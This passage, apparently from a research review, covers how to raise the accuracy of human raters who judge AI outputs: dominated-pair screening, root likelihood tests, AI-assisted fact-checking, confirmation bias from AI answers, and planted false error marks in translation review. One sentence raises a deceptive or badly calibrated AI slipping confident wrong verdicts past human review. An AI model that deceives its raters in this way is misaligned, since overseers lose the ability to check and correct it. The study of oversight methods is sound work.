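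When the feedback contains enough information, small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the learned values. But a developer would first have to find out what real raters assume about what they can't see, and those assumptions can differ between raters.

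## Methods for raising rater accuracy

Developers can rarely correct preference data afterwards, because they don't know which judgments were wrong or why. They can instead collect better judgments by screening raters more carefully or helping them check the outputs. The evidence on screening comes mostly from surveys with strictly dominated options. Researchers have tested AI help mainly on mistakes that AI systems made by themselves, and in one translation study they planted false error marks.

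### Screening with dominated pairs

A researcher can show raters a pair with a dominated option and exclude anyone who chooses it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 raters are inattentive and choose the dominated option half the time, and the other 900 are careful and choose it 5% of the time. The test would then exclude about 50 inattentive raters and 45 careful ones. The 5% rate is plausible, since in *Preferences for working in rural clinics among trainee health professionals in Uganda*, 3–8% of the students in each of four professions chose a dominated option, though some of them may have been guessing.

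One test excludes 50 of the 100 inattentive raters and 45 careful ones. Careful raters therefore make up 47% of the people excluded.

Longer tests do better. If a rater's answers are independent, a careful rater gets at least nine out of ten right with probability

$$0.95^{10} + 10 \times 0.95^{9} \times 0.05 = 0.91$$

Someone who guesses does so with probability 11/1,024, or about 1%.

| Rule for passing | Careful raters excluded (of 900) | Inattentive raters excluded (of 100) | Careful share of those excluded |
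|---|---|---|---|
| 1 right out of 1 | 45 | 50 | 47% |
| 9 right out of 10 | 78 | 99 | 44% |
| 8 right out of 10 | 10 | 95 | 10% |

Requiring nine right answers removes almost every guesser but loses more of the careful raters than the single question does. Eight is a better compromise here, because careful raters seldom make three mistakes. The best cutoff would be different with other error rates. MacDonald and colleagues note that survey researchers have no standard for how many failures make someone's data unacceptable.

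Jonker, Roudijk and Maas (2022), in *The Sensitivity and Specificity of Repeated and Dominant Choice Tasks*, tested such screening by putting dominance tests and repeated questions into four new surveys. They then measured the tests' sensitivity (the share of bad respondents caught, 50% for the single question above) and specificity (the share of good respondents passed, 95% above). Both depended on the kind of bad answering, the number of options per question and the number of tests. Jonker and colleagues call the tests unreliable. In all but one scenario, the tests did considerably worse than a root likelihood test.

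A root likelihood test needs no extra questions because it uses all of a person's ordinary answers. A researcher fits a choice model with separate weights for each person, then takes the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the choices the person actually made:

$$\text{RLH} = (p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n)^{1/n}$$

A rater whose four choices had predicted probabilities of 90%, 80%, 90% and 40% scores 0.71, the geometric mean. Guessing between two options should give about 0.5, but a model with individual weights for each rater will partly fit random answers by chance, so the cutoff has to be higher. Sawtooth Software's *False Positives in the Test for Identifying Random Respondents* (2020) explains how to find the cutoff by simulating random respondents, scoring them, and setting it at the level that 95% of them fall below, which lets the other 5% pass.

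Researchers can also remove the influence of random responders on the estimates without excluding anyone. *The Garbage Class Mixed Logit Model* does this by including a group for random responders in the choice model. In four reanalysed surveys, this had the same effect as screening by root likelihood.

Jonker and colleagues' benchmark was also a choice model fitted to the answers, which may have favoured the root likelihood test. A bigger problem for rating AI outputs is that root likelihood measures consistency, not accuracy. A rater who always picks the longer output is perfectly predictable and would pass easily if the model included length. A dominance test would catch that rater if the longer output were the worse one.

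Dominance tests are also more practical for people who rate AI outputs than for survey respondents. Ten tests would double the length of a ten-question survey but add little to the work of a rater who will judge hundreds of pairs.

### Why easy pairs don't certify raters for hard ones

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *HREF*, used a test of this kind to recruit raters for AI outputs. They gave 50 people ten pairs of outputs that were easy to tell apart, though one did not necessarily dominate the other. They recruited 16 of the 50, requiring at least nine correct answers.

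All 50 applicants had a university degree and an approval rate above 99% on the recruitment site Prolific. If only those 16 passed, and the pass rates calculated above applied, only about a third of the applicants were careful. Some of the "easy" pairs may also have been harder than intended.

The 16 recruits then judged 1,752 ordinary pairs, with four judgments per pair. On average, a rater matched the most common verdict of the other three 67.0% of the time, compared with 48.2% for picking at random. The rate was 59.5% for open questions and 74.3% for reasoning about numerical data, where answers are easier to check. These rates measure agreement rather than accuracy, and part of the disagreement is probably a matter of taste. Still, raters who had scored well on easy pairs often disagreed on ordinary ones.

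Anyone who pays attention finds the flaw in an easy pair, so easy pairs don't measure how well a rater finds subtle flaws. Suppose one rater finds 60% of subtle flaws and another finds 10%, and both choose correctly 95% of the time when they find the flaw and 45% of the time when they miss it. Both get about 95% of easy pairs right, but the first gets 75% of hard pairs right and the second gets 50%.

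To tell these two raters apart, a developer needs hard pairs with known answers. If a test had 20 such pairs and a pass mark of 13, about 90% of raters like the first would pass, as would about 13% of raters like the second. Developers could make the pairs by planting errors, but they would need to plant the kind that raters must catch in the real task, because someone who is good at spotting a wrong date may be bad at spotting a wrong drug dose.

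### Showing raters evidence or a verdict

If even careful raters miss most flaws, selecting better raters won't help much, and raters need help with checking. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested several kinds of AI help at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Online workers judged whether a sentence from an answer by Google's chatbot Gemini was accurate, and they could search the web. For each of 1,918 sentences, the reference answer was the majority verdict of three raters specially trained in fact-checking. The study did not test whether raters detect dominated outputs, because the mistakes were Gemini's own and the workers judged single sentences.

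The AI assistant was a Gemini model trained for the task. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained what the quotations implied and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. They defined the assistant's confidence as the share of usable runs that gave that verdict.

The study compared ten groups of workers, each under a different condition. One group had no help. Eight saw different parts of the assistant's work, such as only the search results, or the verdict with a confidence score. The last group saw two versions that argued for opposite verdicts. These are some of the results for the 280 sentences on which the assistant's confidence was 62% or lower.

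| What the workers saw | Accuracy on all 280 | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Arguments for both verdicts | 64.9% | No significant change | No significant change |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row and the AI's accuracy on these sentences, which was 60.5%.

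Search results with quotations were the only kind of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. The gain came from the sentences that the AI had judged correctly. Where the AI was wrong, accuracy rose from 61.5% to 64.0%, which could easily be chance, but the evidence did no detectable harm. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped workers more when the AI was right, but when it was wrong they did worse than guessing.

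In the earlier accuracy formula, quotations raise $d$, the chance of finding the flaw. A verdict also gives raters something to follow when they find no flaw, so a correct verdict raises $g$ and an incorrect one lowers it.

If the effects in the table stayed the same, showing raters the AI's verdict would make them more accurate than showing them only evidence once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. But above about 76%, the AI's verdict alone would be more accurate than the raters who had seen it, so showing the verdict would be the best option only when the AI's accuracy was between about 74% and 76%.

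### Dividing the work between people and AI

On all 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time, individual workers without help 75.1%, and the majority of several workers 80.6%. Jain and colleagues got a better result by accepting the AI's verdict whenever its confidence was above 62% and using the workers' majority verdict for the other 280 sentences (14.6%).

The AI was right on about 92.4% of the sentences it kept. On the rest, the unaided majority was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Overall accuracy was therefore

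$$0.854 \times 92.4\% + 0.146 \times 71.3\% = 89.3\%$$

In a later round, workers saw the search results and quotations. Their majority verdict was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, and overall accuracy rose to 91.3%. The evidence probably doesn't explain all of this improvement, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again and many had already practised. The researchers also chose the 62% cutoff on the same sentences they used to report the results, which tends to overstate how well the method would work on new ones.

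Dividing the work this way depends on the AI having low confidence when it is likely to be wrong. About 125 of its confident verdicts were wrong, and no person saw those sentences. A deceptive or badly calibrated AI could make many more of these errors.

### Practice and bonuses

Without any help, later workers from the same pool had an individual accuracy of 82.7% on all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. On the 280 difficult sentences, their accuracy was 74.1%, slightly above what earlier workers had achieved with quotations. Evidence no longer improved accuracy significantly, and showing the assistant's full output, including its verdict and confidence, lowered it to 70.0%.

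Practice is the most likely reason, but the researchers didn't assign practice at random. Less capable workers may have dropped out, and some who stayed may have seen the same sentences before. Whatever the reason, a developer who tests an assistant on new raters can't assume that it will still help them a few months later.

Jain and colleagues also tried paying for accuracy. Workers who completed at least six ratings and got at least 80% of them right earned a bonus equal to their hourly pay. Unaided workers were right 68.9% of the time with the bonus and 67.3% without it, which isn't a significant difference. The bonus also didn't stop workers from following the AI's wrong verdicts. The bonus should have helped more if carelessness had been the main problem.

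### When raters know what the AI thinks

Unlike the workers who saw only quotations, raters often know what the AI concluded, because the output they're judging is its own answer. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments on this situation. Participants knew that the AI was usually but not always right. Both experiments used questions with two possible answers, one of them correct, rather than pairs of outputs.

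In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first answer, questioned GPT-3.5 about it, and answered again. Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but GPT-3.5 was right on 75% of the questions when the researchers asked it directly.

Each of the 192 participants had one question that GPT-3.5 had answered wrongly when asked directly, and 72 of them got it right. Their overall accuracy of 71% implies that participants also rejected about 100 of GPT-3.5's 576 right answers, which is more than the number of wrong answers they corrected.

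Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations that ended well. In 40 of them, participants had caught the AI contradicting itself, pieced together the answer from several replies, or both. In another 20, the AI had switched to the right answer during the conversation. Catching contradictions may not work against a more capable AI that is wrong but consistent.

In one study, half of the participants first read AI-written arguments for both answers. They did better than the others on questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong, though the researchers hadn't planned this comparison. Their overall accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the rest, but the test for an overall benefit wasn't statistically significant. In Jain and colleagues' study, arguments for both verdicts made no difference, even where the AI was wrong. Workers shown both arguments had to read twice as much text as in any other condition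 and may have ignored it.

The second experiment gave people much more time and access to the web. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4, whose answers were right 75% of the time, and then did about 20 minutes of online research. Half also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to help them check its answer.

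The list didn't improve accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without it. In the first wave of 67 freelancers, those with the list did significantly worse than those without it. This difference disappeared in the second wave, in which people earned $15 for each correct answer and could stop early or continue longer. The list didn't help partly because of the quality of its suggestions. Subject experts thought that only about 40% of them would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

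Doing research also made the freelancers more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers, even in the wave that earned bonuses. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, people's tendency to look for and favour information that fits what they already believe. For example, someone who confirms three claims in an explanation may trust its conclusion more, even though the fourth is wrong.

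It is hard to tell how much seeing GPT-4's answer contributed. Non-experts researching difficult legal or medical questions can find misleading information even without seeing an AI answer. Only ten people did the research without one. They were also right 73% of the time on average, but the comparison is rough because the group was so small and individual scores ranged from 50% to 90%.

The two studies suggest that finding relevant evidence for raters works better than telling them what to look for, especially if they don't know the AI's verdict. But the studies also used different tasks and AI models, so this explanation needs a direct test.

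### Reviewing someone else's error marks

Raters can also build on other people's work. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) studied professional translators who mark each error in machine translations and its severity. In a second stage, a translator reviewed existing marks and could delete them, change them or add new ones. The marks came from the same translator, another translator or an automatic system, and the reviewer didn't know which.

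To test whether reviewers trusted existing error marks too much, the researchers added false marks to the evaluations and left the translations unchanged. In one document from each of two language pairs, they marked a random word or two in each passage as a major error, avoiding anything that earlier raters had marked.

| | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| False marks left unchanged, average reviewer | 12.8% | 24.8% |
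| False marks left unchanged, median reviewer | 8.8% | 13.5% |

Most reviewers caught most of the false marks, but a few accepted a large share of them. One English–German reviewer left 78.8% of them unchanged. A developer who uses this method could plant a few false marks to identify such reviewers.

Review helped mainly by catching errors that the first reading had missed. Even translators who reviewed their own error marks added 30% more for Chinese–English and 41% more for English–German. Some of these additions may be false alarms, since nobody had a complete list of the real errors.

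Riley and colleagues measured quality by whether separate groups of translators came to agree more. Before review, two translators' marks ranked a pair of translations the same way 53% of the time for Chinese–English and 57% for English–German. After both sets of marks had been reviewed, agreement rose to 57% and 66%, respectively. The groups never saw each other's marks, so they couldn't have reached agreement by copying, though they could still have missed the same errors.

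When translators started from error marks made by automatic systems, their evaluations also came closer to the reviewed human ones and took 2–12% less time than when they started from nothing. The automatic systems had found far fewer errors than people did, so reviewers had to add many. AI critics for code, by contrast, raised too many false complaints.

### Attention, finding the flaw and weighing it

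These methods address different reasons that raters choose the worse output. Screening removes raters who don't pay attention. Quotations and second readings help raters find the flaw. Other methods, such as rubrics, are supposed to help them decide how much a flaw matters.

How much each method can raise accuracy depends on where the errors come from. This example uses the earlier invented numbers, except that 10% of raters now guess. The other 90% find 40% of flaws, and they are right 95% of the time when they find a flaw and 45% of the time when they don't.

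| Change | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 63.5% |
| Screening removes every guesser | 65.0% |
| Everyone who finds a flaw chooses correctly | 65.3% |
| A second reading finds 40% of the flaws that the first one missed | 74.3% |

Even perfect screening adds only 1.5 percentage points, because the careful raters also miss most of the flaws. The second reading adds almost 11 points by raising the share of flaws found from 40% to 64%. This estimate assumes that the first reading doesn't bias the second, but the false marks in the translation study show that it sometimes does.

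When a survey lists every attribute, people have little to find, so screening and clearer instructions matter more. When the facts are visible but comparing them takes work, doing that work for people can be very effective, as it was with the split gambles and the explained health plans. Less evidence supports methods that help people weigh the options. Lawyers who scored memos with rubrics matched the intended order less often than lawyers who only compared them.

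Developers could test whether raters miss errors or misjudge their importance by planting one error in a copy of a good output, then asking raters to choose between the two versions and mark anything wrong with either. A rater who marks the planted error but still prefers the flawed copy either weighed the error badly or had a reason that the developer should hear. If a rater marks nothing, more instructions about what counts as a serious error won't help, because the rater needs help with checking.
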